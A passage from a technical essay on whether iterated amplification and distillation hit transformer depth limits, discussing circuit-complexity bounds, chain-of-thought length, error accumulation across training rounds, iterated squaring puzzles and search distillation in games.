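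Cryptographers conjecture that working in parallel cannot speed up iterated squaring, but only for suitable values of p, such as the product of two large primes. The experiment used a prime p below 1,000. Anyone who knows that p is prime can first reduce the exponent 2ⁿ modulo p − 1, so this version has a shortcut, which the networks without a chain failed to learn.

A chain can also make a function easier to learn, even when one pass has enough layers to compute it. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that must discover which k positions matter and tell whether they contain an odd number of ones. It needs a very large number of updates when trained on the answer alone, but only one if it also sees the correct intermediate results during training. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*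 (2026) finds a similar advantage when all positions are included in the count. These problems are in TC0, so a shortage of layers can't explain the difference.

The failures on permutation products may have the same cause. Transformers with up to 16 layers have learned to track permutations of five objects through 100 symbols without a chain, so the lists in such experiments are not necessarily too long for one pass. Having a network predict the intermediate results doesn't rule out this explanation, because each result is also hard to learn to compute in one pass.

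### How short can the chain be?

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved minimum lengths for transformers in which each attention head looks at just one position:

| Problem | Minimum length grows as | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones among N bits odd? | N | The running answer after each bit |
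| Multiplying two N-digit numbers | N | About N log N tokens, using a Fourier transform |
| Finding the median of N numbers | N | A sorted list of the lower half |
| Finding whether a route exists in a network of E one-way links between V points | E log V | A transcript of a breadth-first search |

The proof fixes some of the input bits so that they draw the attention heads away from the rest. Every vector in the network then depends on at most c of the remaining free bits, where c doesn't grow with N. Each written token therefore depends on only a few free bits, and fixing those as well determines the token. If the chain is much shorter than N, every token, including the answer, can be determined this way while most of the input is still free. But in the odd-or-even problem, flipping a single free bit reverses the correct answer, so a chain this short can't give the correct answer for every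 input.

Trained networks, which used ordinary attention, behaved much as these bounds suggest. On strings of up to 500 bits, a network still succeeded when it wrote only every second or third running answer, but it failed with larger gaps. For the median, leaving out every other number already caused some failures.

Still, the theorem does not prove that real models need chains this long. Ordinary attention can average over many positions, and the first three problems in the table are in TC0, so in principle a transformer could solve them without writing any reasoning steps. Amiri and colleagues argue that transformers rarely learn such solutions on long inputs, because the solutions require very finely tuned weights. They leave open whether a more realistic kind of transformer could learn to use much shorter chains.

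More layers can also reduce the number of tokens needed. A 50-layer network that resolves one definition per layer could work through the chain of 1,000 definitions by writing down only every fiftieth value, for a total of 20 tokens including the answer. For permutation products, ten layers that each merge neighbouring pairs would combine 1,024 entries per token. The saving is smaller when later steps need many different intermediate values, because the model has to write down each value before its first layer can use it.

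### One transcript or many parallel calls

*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) compares writing out every node of a question tree with solving whole levels at once. Each node has a vector. A leaf's answer is its own vector, and any other node's answer is whichever of its children's answers best matches that node's vector. For instance, finding the US state whose highest mountain is lowest first requires finding the highest mountain in each state. True-or-false formulas are a special case of these trees, so a fixed number of layers is not enough to solve the trees in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1.

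For a tree with n nodes and about log n levels, the costs are roughly:

| | Layers | Tokens written | Total work | Time with unlimited processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deep pass | log n | None | n² log² n | log n |
| Written transcript | Fixed | n | n² log² n | n |

The total work grows at the same rate, but the transcript takes far longer because each token can be generated only after the one before it. Writing only about log n tokens is not enough, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. A separate call for each node avoids both problems, since shallow networks can answer all the questions on one level in parallel. The earlier tree of 1,111,111 nodes takes 13 sequential acts if H asks everything at once, but a transcript with one token per node takes 1,111,111 sequential passes.

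This comparison understates how many tokens the transcript would need. Yehudai and colleagues supply the whole tree in advance and label each node with its parent, whereas in amplification H has to write the questions, so each node might take hundreds of tokens.

### What a depth-first run has to remember

A single model can also work through the tree depth first, finishing one branch before starting the next. In an ordinary transcript, everything it writes stays in the context, the text the model can read. At 2,000 tokens per node, the tree above would fill more than two billion tokens, but the model only needs the path from the root to the current node, which is at most seven unfinished questions, or 14,000 tokens. Running all the branches in parallel is fastest but may leave a million questions unfinished at once.

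Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained transformers to mark which parts of their reasoning can be erased. The model writes one marker when it starts a subquestion, another before the answer and a third after it. A simple program then deletes the working and keeps the answer. This can happen at every level of the tree. For formulas that alternate "for every" and "there exists" over ten variables, erasing the working cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. On problems that ask whether any choice of true and false satisfies a ten-variable formula, a small transformer with an ordinary chain was right half the time, as if guessing, while one that erased its working was always right. Erasing saves memory, but the model still generates just as many tokens in sequence.

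Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, go further by giving each subquestion a fresh context. The parent waits in storage and receives only the answer, much as H does in HCH. They prove that what a model can solve with contexts of polynomial length depends on how it uses them:

| Use of context | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| One growing transcript | P |
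| Regular summaries, or calls nested to a fixed depth | PSPACE |
| Calls nested to any depth | EXP |

The proof for the last row resembles the one for weak HCH, and calls may again nest exponentially deep. The model also answers a repeated question from scratch unless the earlier answer was saved. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's erasing rule with an external memory, which could in principle store such answers.

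Yang and colleagues also trained three copies of a four-layer network to imitate an exact search of positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board:

| | Ordinary chain | PENCIL | Recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the whole search | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Same, on longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Named the right winner | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Named the right winner with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |

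The last three columns of the bottom two rows matter for distillation, because a model can match nearly all of a search's answers without carrying out the search correctly. Even with recursive calls, the network failed on most of the longer searches. A small context makes each step easier, but a long run still needs very reliable steps. If each call is right 99.9% of the time and any error spoils the result, a run of 1,000 calls succeeds about 37% of the time.

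### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) claim that progress on many important problems requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem "inherently serial" if polynomial-size circuits can't solve it with depth that grows only as a fixed power of log n, where n is the input size. Under this definition, multiplying permutations is a parallel problem, even though a fixed number of layers probably can't do it in one pass. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit is inherently serial, assuming that some problems in P are.

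Their list of probable examples includes predicting the motion of many colliding bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions. Colliding balls can simulate a computer, so a fast parallel method for predicting their motion would also speed up every other computation in P. The argument is weaker for school mathematics. A word problem can be written as an arithmetic circuit, and evaluating such circuits is P-complete if they can be any size, but a typical problem has only a handful of steps, and a network with dozens of layers might have enough depth to perform them all.

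The most useful evidence comes from mathematics benchmarks, and compares writing one long chain of reasoning with using the same number of tokens to write several short chains and take a majority vote. Liu and colleagues cite results from Aggarwal and Welleck in which longer chains consistently did better. With equal token counts, the gain can't come from more computation alone. But voting is a poor use of parallel computation, because every chain attempts the whole question and none can use another's results. The experiment did not test a question tree, which divides the work.

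They also cite a study of simulated robots in which a network with 8 layers of 256 units controlled a humanoid better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units. The wider network had roughly a hundred times as many parameters, so having too few is unlikely to explain its worse performance. The difference could still reflect how well each network trained, as could the conflicting results from language models of different shapes.

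Running more passes in sequence does not always add serial power. Diffusion models start from noise and refine their output over many steps, but Liu and colleagues prove that if each pass is limited to TC0, even unlimited refinement leaves the model in TC0. A well-trained diffusion model converges quickly, so a fixed number of steps gets close enough to the final result. The theorem assumes that the output does not grow more complex with the input and that the model has learned the standard objective. It might not apply to a model that writes a long answer by diffusion or learns to store intermediate results in its drafts.

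Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may solve most cases of a serial problem, or get close enough to be useful. They construct decision problems in which even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial, but nobody knows how common these are in practice. They also say that shallow models would need exponentially many weights, but their assumption implies only that the number must grow faster than any polynomial.

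For a question tree, the hypothesis would be a problem only if the function computed at the root is inherently serial. Adding more copies of H would then help little beyond some point, and a distilled model would need either a long chain of written reasoning or some other way to run more layers.

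## Does distilling one level at a time avoid the depth limit?

Each round of iterated amplification adds only one level of decomposition to what the current model can already answer, so the model never has to learn a deep tree all at once. If each new level is a small change, it might seem that a model could keep learning levels forever.

The next model can't use the current one as a component. Let fₖ be the function that a tree with k levels computes, and suppose that imitation has been perfect so far, so X computes fₖ in its L layers. Amplify(X) computes fₖ₊₁ by running all L layers several times, with H's work in between. The next model has to compute fₖ₊₁ from the question alone, in a single run of L layers. It can do this if X left some layers unused, or if fₖ₊₁ has a shallower form than "compute fₖ, then combine the results". Otherwise no setting of the weights gives the right answers,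 even though the tree is only one level deeper.

For example, suppose each layer can resolve one definition in a chain that has no shortcut. A nine-layer model can learn chains of one definition, then two, and so on up to nine. It cannot learn chains of ten, even though the tenth round adds only one definition, just as each earlier round did.

Small rounds make learning easier, sometimes much easier. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the prompt lists k permutations and the model has to apply them in order to a starting item. Before each one, the model must also apply a hidden permutation, which is not in the prompt and has to be learned from examples. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this. But if it trains only on full-length problems, any method in a broad class that approximates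 gradient descent needs either exponentially many examples in k or exponential computation. If the training data also include problems with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to k permutations, both requirements become polynomial.

The network in that proof has all its layers from the start. Eight layers are enough for k = 128, but the same construction needs nine for k = 256, and no curriculum can add the ninth.

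### What "arbitrarily capable" hides

One version of the hope is that, with an arbitrarily capable learning system, the model would match HCH cut off at depth k after k rounds. "Arbitrarily capable" here assumes both that training finds the best available weights and that some setting of the weights computes the k-level tree. Better training helps only with the first assumption. If the network has too few layers, even perfect training finds only the best approximation the architecture allows, and H builds the next level on that approximation.

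*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi et al., 2026) makes the second assumption explicit. Under its definition, a model has internalized a slower procedure only if some set of weights in the same architecture gives the procedure's output on every input in less time.

### What reaching the limit would look like

A depth limit should show up in the imitation gap, which is the difference in accuracy between Amplify(X) and X on questions of a given depth. When training works, Amplify(X) is more accurate at first and X catches up. If X has too few layers for some level, Amplify(X) can still answer well at that level, because it relies only on levels that X has mastered, but X stops catching up. At the next level, H has to combine X's bad answers.

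Suppose H needs two subanswers and both must be right. If X is right 99% of the time at level 9, Amplify(X) is right about 98% of the time at level 10. But if X can learn only enough to be right 40% of the time at level 10, Amplify(X) is right only about 16% of the time at level 11, and X then trains on mostly wrong answers.

The gap between X and Amplify(X) might close again at level 11, because X could learn to imitate the wrong answers, so the gap is an unreliable warning sign. On test tasks with known answers, researchers can train an identical network on those answers as a control. If the control succeeds where X fails, the likely cause is inherited errors. If both fail at the same level, the cause could be too few layers or difficulty in training, and adding layers would help distinguish the two.

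### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran this kind of control when they introduced iterated amplification. They used five tasks, each of which gives the model a set of facts and asks questions about them. At full size:

| Task | How H splits a question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation of 64 items up to 63 times | Applies half the power twice, with one more lookup if the power is odd | 7,000 |
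| Evaluate a variable from a list of 64 definitions | Evaluates y and z, then looks up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Add up a function's values over all six-bit strings that match a pattern such as 0??1?? | Replaces the first "?" with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that contains a given point, in a forest of 64 points | Finds a point on the way to the labelled one and asks about that | 20,000 |
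| Find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | Finds the first point on the route and asks for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Model X had six layers that processed the facts before the question arrived, and three more in which the question attended to the results. A small decoder then wrote a one- or two-symbol answer. Training began with problems of size 8, and the size increased whenever X matched at least 85% of its training answers, until it reached 64.

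X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as an identical network trained on the true answers. That network needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed only enough calls to H to train a model to imitate it, as listed in the table. Generating X's training answers roughly doubled the computation per question.

For permutation powers, Christiano and colleagues also plotted accuracy by recursion depth. Amplify(X) soon became perfect at squaring and cubing, which H can do without help from X. The higher powers followed in order, up to powers 32 through 63. X was always less accurate than Amplify(X), and Amplify(X) at each depth was slightly less accurate than X at the depth below. Accuracy also dropped each time the problems got bigger.

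### Why nine layers may have been enough

These results show that a model can learn from its own amplified answers, but they are weak evidence about the depth limit, because nine layers are probably enough to solve all five tasks.

H's procedure for the 63rd power makes 63 lookups in series if followed literally, but repeated doubling takes about six rounds. After six layers, each item's vector could record where the item lands after every number of applications up to 63, and answering the question would only require reading off one entry. The 63 destinations take 378 bits, which could fit in X's vectors of 512 numbers. H's decomposition also doubles the power at each level, so absorbing another level should take about one more layer, and training stopped before X ran out of layers.

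In the pattern task, H splits the question up to six times, but the answer is a sum, so attention can collect all the matching values in one layer and the six levels reduce to roughly one. In the forest task, each point can store which others it can reach within a given distance, and doubling that distance six times covers all 64 points.

The lists in the definitions task are shallow because the variables' inputs are drawn at random. The task would have been much harder if the 56 variables without fixed values had formed a single chain. By a rough calculation, the average variable is fewer than four levels above the fixed values, and fewer than one in ten are more than seven levels above them. The random networks are shallow too. With 64 points and 128 links, the distance between two points joined by a route averages about five links and is rarely more than nine. A model that handled one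 level or one link per layer could therefore answer most of these questions.

The control network also had nine layers and learned the same tasks, so a shortage of layers did not limit either model. A test of depth would need lists in which every definition depends on the one just before it and on another earlier variable. With 56 levels and no shortcut, each of the nine layers would have to resolve more than six definitions on average.

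### How errors grow from level to level

A model can also fail long before it runs out of layers. Suppose that X answers the simplest subquestions correctly 99% of the time, that H needs three subanswers at each level, and that H's answer is right only if all three are. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, accuracy after d levels is 0.99 raised to the power 3ᵈ:

| Levels | Bottom answers that must all be right | Accuracy |
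|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97% |
| 2 | 9 | 91% |
| 3 | 27 | 76% |
| 4 | 81 | 44% |
| 5 | 243 | 9% |

This assumes that each new model imitates its target perfectly. If imitation adds another 1% of errors each round, accuracy after five levels is under 3%.

If H corrects errors by taking the majority of three independent attempts at each subanswer, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%, so all three subanswers are right 99.9% of the time. Voting removes errors faster than the next level adds them as long as each attempt is wrong less than about one time in eight.

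Independent attempts are hard to get from a single model, because it may make the same mistake every time. H could vary the wording or split the question differently. In the 2018 shortest-path task, the script that stood in for H used facts it could look up to check that a proposed first point was next to the start. If it had two valid candidates, it asked which was closer to the destination.

Another option is to train several models and keep only the answers that most of them agree on as new training data. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained small transformers on their own answers to gradually harder problems. When five models multiplied five-digit by six-digit numbers, they were right 31% of the time on average, but the training set made from answers that at least four of the five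 agreed on was 93.3% correct.

Distillation can also correct some errors, since a model that learns the general pattern may ignore scattered exceptions. Lee and colleagues added wrong answers to the training data for addition and ran five more rounds. The models tolerated errors up to a threshold, beyond which accuracy on the next length collapsed. This threshold was higher after 20 rounds of training than after 5. Realistic mistakes, such as dropped digits, did more damage than random numbers. Even as overall performance improved, the models became less accurate on the problems they had got wrong, because repetition reinforced those mistakes.

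None of these methods adds the layers that X lacks. If every copy of X fails on the same questions because the architecture is too shallow, the copies may well agree on a wrong answer, and voting would accept it. Checking against known facts would catch the error, but X still could not learn to give the right answer in one pass.

### Repeated rounds with language models

The closest language-model version of the full loop is an addition experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023). Zhang and Parkes trained a model with 582 million parameters both to write a sum immediately and to write out one step of column addition, which leaves a problem with one digit fewer. To produce a training answer for numbers of a new length, the model guessed the rest of the sum after one step, after two, and so on up to five, then took a majority vote of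 the five guesses. Zhang and Parkes discarded the problem if the model gave different answers for a + b and b + a. The next model learned to write the sum immediately.

After training on correct sums of up to six digits, the model taught itself to add one more digit in each of 22 rounds, and then failed to learn 29-digit addition well enough to continue. The final model's accuracy without written steps fell off steeply:

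| Digits | 1–29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98–100% | 88% | 79% | 52% | 26% | 2% | 0% |

Zhang and Parkes blame accumulated errors, and suggest that a larger model or stricter checks might get further. A lack of layers probably isn't the cause, because addition is in AC0, meaning constant-depth circuits can compute it, and the model runs a new forward pass for every digit it writes.

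Lee and colleagues later got much further with addition in the usual digit order. Without filtering, training on the model's own answers collapsed after a few rounds. When they threw out suspiciously short answers, a six-layer model kept its accuracy above 98% for numbers up to 70 digits. With filtering, a model could also multiply two nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds, but only because it wrote out the partial products. When it had to give products directly, its answers on slightly larger numbers were too inaccurate to be useful training data for the next round.

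Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether a model can absorb written steps one at a time. Their transformers first learned to write every intermediate state of a simple automaton, for up to 25 steps, and then trained on transcripts with progressively more states removed. Networks trained on the final answer alone failed. With gradual removal, four layers were often enough to answer directly, and sometimes one was. For a fixed number of parameters, wider networks succeeded more often than deeper ones, and 25-layer networks did badly. The networks had therefore probably found a more parallel method than computing one step per layer, though it was less reliable on inputs unlike the training data. Such methods exist for the automata in this experiment, which counted in a cycle or tracked permutations of three objects, so the experiment didn't test tasks that lack one.

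Experiments on broader tasks have run for fewer rounds, and some gains level off almost immediately. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model generates many candidate programs for each task, then trains on those that pass a strict check. Over three rounds, the share of programs that passed on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. The share of tasks the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts started at 84% and reached 100% by the second round. After that, training only made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve with enough attempts.

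Different measures can also move in opposite directions. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes models that learn to fill in the unstated reasoning behind a text and then train on the result. They got better at predicting new text through four rounds, and their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, also improved. But in one test on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, their scores fell from round to round, though they stayed above those of models trained on the raw text.

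In *Ask to Distill* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write code from a larger model over three rounds. The last two rounds together added only 0.44 percentage points. But the teacher stayed the same throughout, whereas in iterated amplification the target is supposed to improve whenever the model does, so this plateau is weak evidence against iterated amplification.

The company Deep Cogito has used the name "iterated distillation and amplification" for training commercial models. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* presents models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and describes the technique as promising but still at an early stage. Benchmark scores for finished models don't show how much each round contributed, so we can't tell from them whether more rounds would bring further gains.

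A distilled model can also beat the slower system that produced its training data. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model generates eight solutions to each problem, checks them itself and trains on those it accepts. In most settings, one answer from the trained model was better than running the same sampling and checking with the original model at test time. The trained model does not have to fit a longer chain of steps into one pass, because generating eight solutions in parallel adds no serial depth and the model can still write out its reasoning.

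*LoOPSD* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It builds a teacher by repeating some of the current model's layers, so the teacher performs more sequential steps per token. It then trains the model, without the repeats, to match the teacher's predictions. Each round builds the next teacher from the improved model. The process ends when no repeated block helps on validation data, or after a set number of rounds. If no block helps, the model may have learned everything the extra layers added, or repeating its layers may have stopped being useful.

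## Can training store enough in the weights to save the steps?

Training involves many steps that must happen in order. Suppose a 100-layer model goes through 500,000 updates. Each update starts from the weights the last one left and sends data forward and then backward through the layers, so training passes through about 100 million layers in sequence. If the weights store the results, a single forward pass might not have to repeat the work, and a limit of 100 layers would matter much less.

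Training can save the steps for any work that does not depend on the particular question. In the transit example, copies of H ask what a tram costs to maintain and how long a bus lasts. These questions recur from city to city, and a model can learn the answers once. The same goes for theorems and standard chess openings. A stored answer removes the whole branch below it, however deep. If the bottom six levels of an eleven-level tree deal only with general questions like these, the model has five levels left to work through.

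After training, a model must still carry out the longest chain of steps that depend on something new in the question. For a new list of permutations, that chain is the whole computation. There are about 10²²⁸ different lists of 128 even permutations of five objects (the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce), so training can cover almost none of them. Even if a model memorizes how any two permutations combine, it can only compute a list's running products once it has the list.

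### Stored results as advice

Complexity theorists represent stored results as "advice", a string of bits that a computation receives along with its input. The advice may depend on the length n of the input but not on the input itself, and its length must be polynomial in n. There is no limit on the work that goes into preparing it, so it could come from a billion years of training. It can even contain facts that no program can compute.

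Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with suitable advice, transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in non-uniform TC0, the version of TC0 in which the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated. The advice for length n describes the circuit for that length, and the transformer evaluates the circuit level by level. The advice adds power because non-uniform TC0 contains some problems that no program can solve.

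Even with advice, a transformer can compute only what constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can. The main theorem converts the transformer into a constant-depth circuit that takes both the input and the advice. The advice is one fixed string for each input length n, so we can replace its bits with constants without changing the depth. The circuit's size is still polynomial because the input and advice together have polynomial length. The same argument covers results stored in the weights, which are constants in the circuit from the start.

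Whether training could make it possible to multiply permutations in one pass depends on how the circuit classes differ. If non-uniform TC0 circuits can solve every problem in NC1 but uniform ones cannot, a suitable shallow network exists for every list length, even though no simple program could generate them all, and training might in principle find one. If NC1 is not contained even in non-uniform TC0, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot multiply lists of every length in one pass, however it is trained, unless its number of weights grows faster than any polynomial in the list length. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, treat this stronger separation as the standard conjecture and point out that the limit applies equally to a model distilled from one that writes out its reasoning, because the distilled model still answers in one pass.

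But if we allow advice, the proof that transformers cannot compute the permanent no longer applies, because it works only for uniform circuits. Miles and Viola (2014), in *Shielding circuits with groups*, knew of no lower bound for TC0 circuits in general and had to assume TC0 ≠ NC1, as He and colleagues do.

### Scrambling a list of permutations

If some lists are too hard for every shallow network, random lists are no easier, because we can scramble any list into a random one and still recover its product. The difficulty is therefore not limited to rare, artificial lists.

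Take a very regular list, three copies of the rotation 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1. We can write a permutation as five digits that show where the objects in places 1 to 5 end up, so this rotation is 23451. Now pick three random even permutations. Insert the first one and then its inverse between the first two factors, insert the second and its inverse between the last two, and put the third at the end. Then merge each factor with its new neighbours:

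| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse placed before the factor | None | Inverse of 41325 | Inverse of 35142 |
| Original factor | 23451 | 23451 | 23451 |
| Random permutation placed after it | 41325 | 35142 | 52143 |
| New factor | 13254 | 12453 | 45231 |

For example, the rotation moves the first object to place 2, and 41325 moves it back to place 1, so the first new factor begins with 1.

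The product of the new factors is 43521. The first two random permutations cancel with their inverses, so this is the original product followed by 52143. Undoing 52143 gives 45123, which is the rotation applied three times.

For any original list, each possible set of three new factors comes from exactly one choice of the random permutations. All 216,000 sets are equally likely, so the new list keeps none of the old one's regularity.

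A network that is right on most random lists can therefore solve any list by voting over several scramblings, and even a network only slightly better than guessing would be enough. He and colleagues show that if NC1 lies outside non-uniform TC0, no constant-depth network of polynomial size can beat the 1-in-60 accuracy of guessing on long random lists by more than a negligible amount. Their result builds on a theorem from Miles and Viola's work on keeping circuits from leaking secrets.

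A simple vote does not prove this, because a network that is right 2% of the time might be wrong in one particular way 5% of the time. He and colleagues therefore put another random permutation at the front of the list. The network's errors then follow the same pattern whatever the original list, and a table of 60 frequencies describes that pattern. A circuit can store the table as advice, scramble the list many times, count how often each answer comes up, and find the product that explains the counts. Only one product fits unless all 60 frequencies are nearly equal, in which case the network did no better than chance.

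The argument needs the list to contain only even permutations. If it can contain any of the 120 permutations of five objects, a shallow circuit can count the odd ones to work out whether the product is odd or even. That leaves 60 candidates for the product, which doubles the chance of a correct guess.

### Squaring a number a million times

Permutation products need only logarithmic depth, so a real network might still manage fairly long lists. But cryptographers believe that iterated squaring, with a suitable modulus, needs as many rounds as it has steps. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a computer had worked on it for a set time. Making the solver search for a key would not guarantee that delay, because a thousand computers would finish a thousand times sooner.

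In the puzzle from Rivest and colleagues, the solver starts with a number a and squares it t times modulo n, where n is the product of two large secret primes, p and q. The researchers knew of no way to do this much faster by using more computers.

The person who sets the puzzle can take a shortcut by using φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1). The result is a raised to the power 2ᵗ, and replacing this exponent with its remainder after division by φ(n) does not change the answer. Suppose p = 7 and q = 11, so that n = 77 and φ(n) = 60, and we square 2 ten times. Squaring step by step gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The shortcut is to divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, which leaves 4, and then compute 2⁴ = 16. With large random primes, the results are very unlikely to start repeating this early. Anyone else would first have to find φ(n), which is as hard as factoring n.

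How much training can save depends on which of these numbers are new. Suppose n has 2,048 bits and t is about a million but changes from question to question:

| What stays the same | What training could store | Work left for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only general methods | About a million squarings in a row |
| n | φ(n) | About 2,000 squarings in a row, by the usual method |
| n and a | φ(n), and the powers a, a², a⁴, a⁸ and so on | Products of stored numbers, which constant-depth circuits can compute |

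According to Miles and Viola, it was an open problem in 2014 whether small-depth circuits could do the kind of calculation that remains in the middle row. For the top row, a 100-layer network would have to do 10,000 squarings per layer.

Nobody has proved that the top row has no shortcut, but *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring* (Rotem and Segev, 2020) comes close for "generic" methods, which do arithmetic on the remainders without using how the numbers are written. It shows that any generic speed-up would give a way to factor n, even if the method can prepare in advance and use any polynomial number of parallel processors. A method that uses the digits might escape this result.

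Preparation can also help with a modulus that is new to the model. Dachman-Soled, Loss and O'Neill, in *Breaking RSA Generically Is Equivalent to Factoring, with Preprocessing*, cite earlier work in which precomputation done before the number to factor was known made the best-known factoring methods significantly faster. Some of the work on a new problem may therefore be the same for all problems of its kind, and a model could store the results.

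Asking for only a yes or no would not make repeated squaring easier. *The Cost of Statistical Security in Proofs for Repeated Squaring* (Freitag and Komargodski, 2023) describes the usual assumption that even deciding whether a proposed answer is correct takes about as long as doing all the squarings.

Hash chains are another example. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse, and a chain feeds each output back in as the next input. Knowing φ(n) lets someone skip ahead in repeated squaring, but there is no known equivalent for a hash chain. *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzle* (2023) defines an "iterated sequential function" as one where repeating a single step is the fastest way to get the result, even with many processors. Cryptographers believe that repeated squaring fits this definition and expect much the same of good hash functions, but they have proved neither.

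Stored results can replace computing a chain step by step only if the chain's starting point is known in advance. Rivest and colleagues describe an agent who publishes a new secret every hour, where applying a one-way function to each secret gives the previous one. Because the agent chooses where the chain starts, the agent can pick a secret for a date far in the future, work backwards and store the whole sequence.

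### Are ordinary questions like this?

Cryptographers designed problems such as squaring a 2,048-bit number a million times to have no shortcuts. People rarely ask an adviser to solve them, and a question about transit, medicine or law usually relies on many facts that were in the model's training data. Some commercial models already work without written reasoning. He and colleagues mention Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. It reads the input in one pass and returns a probability for every possible answer. He and colleagues expect one pass to be enough for its intended uses, which include classifying text and routing requests.

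Scrambling proves that random lists are hard, but real lists may not be random. If at most three permutations in a list move anything, a shallow circuit can find them by counting and multiply them. If nearly all the lists people ask about are like this, a one-pass model can be right nearly every time, even though no shallow network is right on every list.

The trick also requires steps that we can undo. H's steps often can't be undone, because a majority vote or a cost estimate discards most of the information in its inputs. In the tests on three-level prerequisite trees, a network given only the fraction of basic skills mastered was right about 80% of the time on random inputs. Ridership and total cost may similarly settle most choices between two transit designs. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious the mistakes are.

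A model can also find a shallower method than the one it learned from. For example, He and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the running product at every position in random lists of even permutations. On long lists, two-layer networks kept track of about the first 8 factors, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. The number of factors per layer rose from 4 to nearly 14, so the deeper networks had probably learned to combine some factors in parallel. Since the lists were random, the networks can't have done this by remembering answers.

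But training does not always find the shallow method. One of the control tasks used a different set of 60 elements, for which constant-depth circuits can compute every product. On lists of 128 elements, networks that did not write out steps were right only a quarter of the time, the accuracy they would get by computing the part of the answer that depends on counting and guessing the rest.

### Telling the two kinds of question apart

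He and colleagues also tested existing reasoning models on mathematics problems, replacing each model's written reasoning with filler and making it answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 60 percentage points, which left them with scores of 13% to 33%. The largest model lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder contest. He and colleagues conclude that the remaining accuracy is the part that needs no serial computation.

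That conclusion seems too strong, because a model can also fail without its reasoning on problems that one pass could solve. Qwen3 models scored at most 3% without written reasoning on a task equivalent to adding up to 16 numbers modulo 60, although a shallow circuit can do this perfectly. Nobody had trained them to answer such questions directly. The scores that remained on MATH-500 are also hard to interpret, since the problems have been public for years and the models may remember some of the answers.

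The trees themselves would provide better evidence. Researchers could sample questions that people really ask, have H split them into subquestions, and record which subquestions recur across questions. They could then remove the recurring ones and measure the longest chain of dependent steps that remains. If that chain is usually five or ten steps long, current models probably have enough layers. If it is often hundreds of steps long, the answer depends on whether those chains have shortcuts.

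To find out, researchers could train models with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers to answer the same questions directly. If the steps are serial, accuracy should drop beyond some chain length, and that length should increase with the number of layers, as it did for permutation lists. If the models answer mostly from stored knowledge, extra layers should matter less than extra parameters, and accuracy should fall when the questions describe an invented city with unfamiliar routes and prices. Without such measurements, only plausible examples support the claim that most real questions are shallow. Chess and Go provide a partial test, because most games soon reach positions that no one has stored.

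## How well do trained policies replace search in games?

Games provide the best measurements of what happens when one forward pass replaces a large tree. In chess and Go, the tree is a search through possible moves and replies. Developers train a policy network to propose the search's chosen move directly. Comparing the network's results with and without search then shows how well it replaces the search.

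### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced a training method called expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Each round has four steps:

1. The current network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
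2. A tree search, guided by the network, chooses a move in each position.
3. A new network trains to predict the search's choices.
4. The new network guides the next search.

This is amplification followed by distillation, except that winning or losing the game supplies an outside reward.

The search in step 2 is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of games from the current position. At each position in its tree, it follows the move with the highest value of roughly

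r/n + c√(log N / n) + wp/(n + 1).

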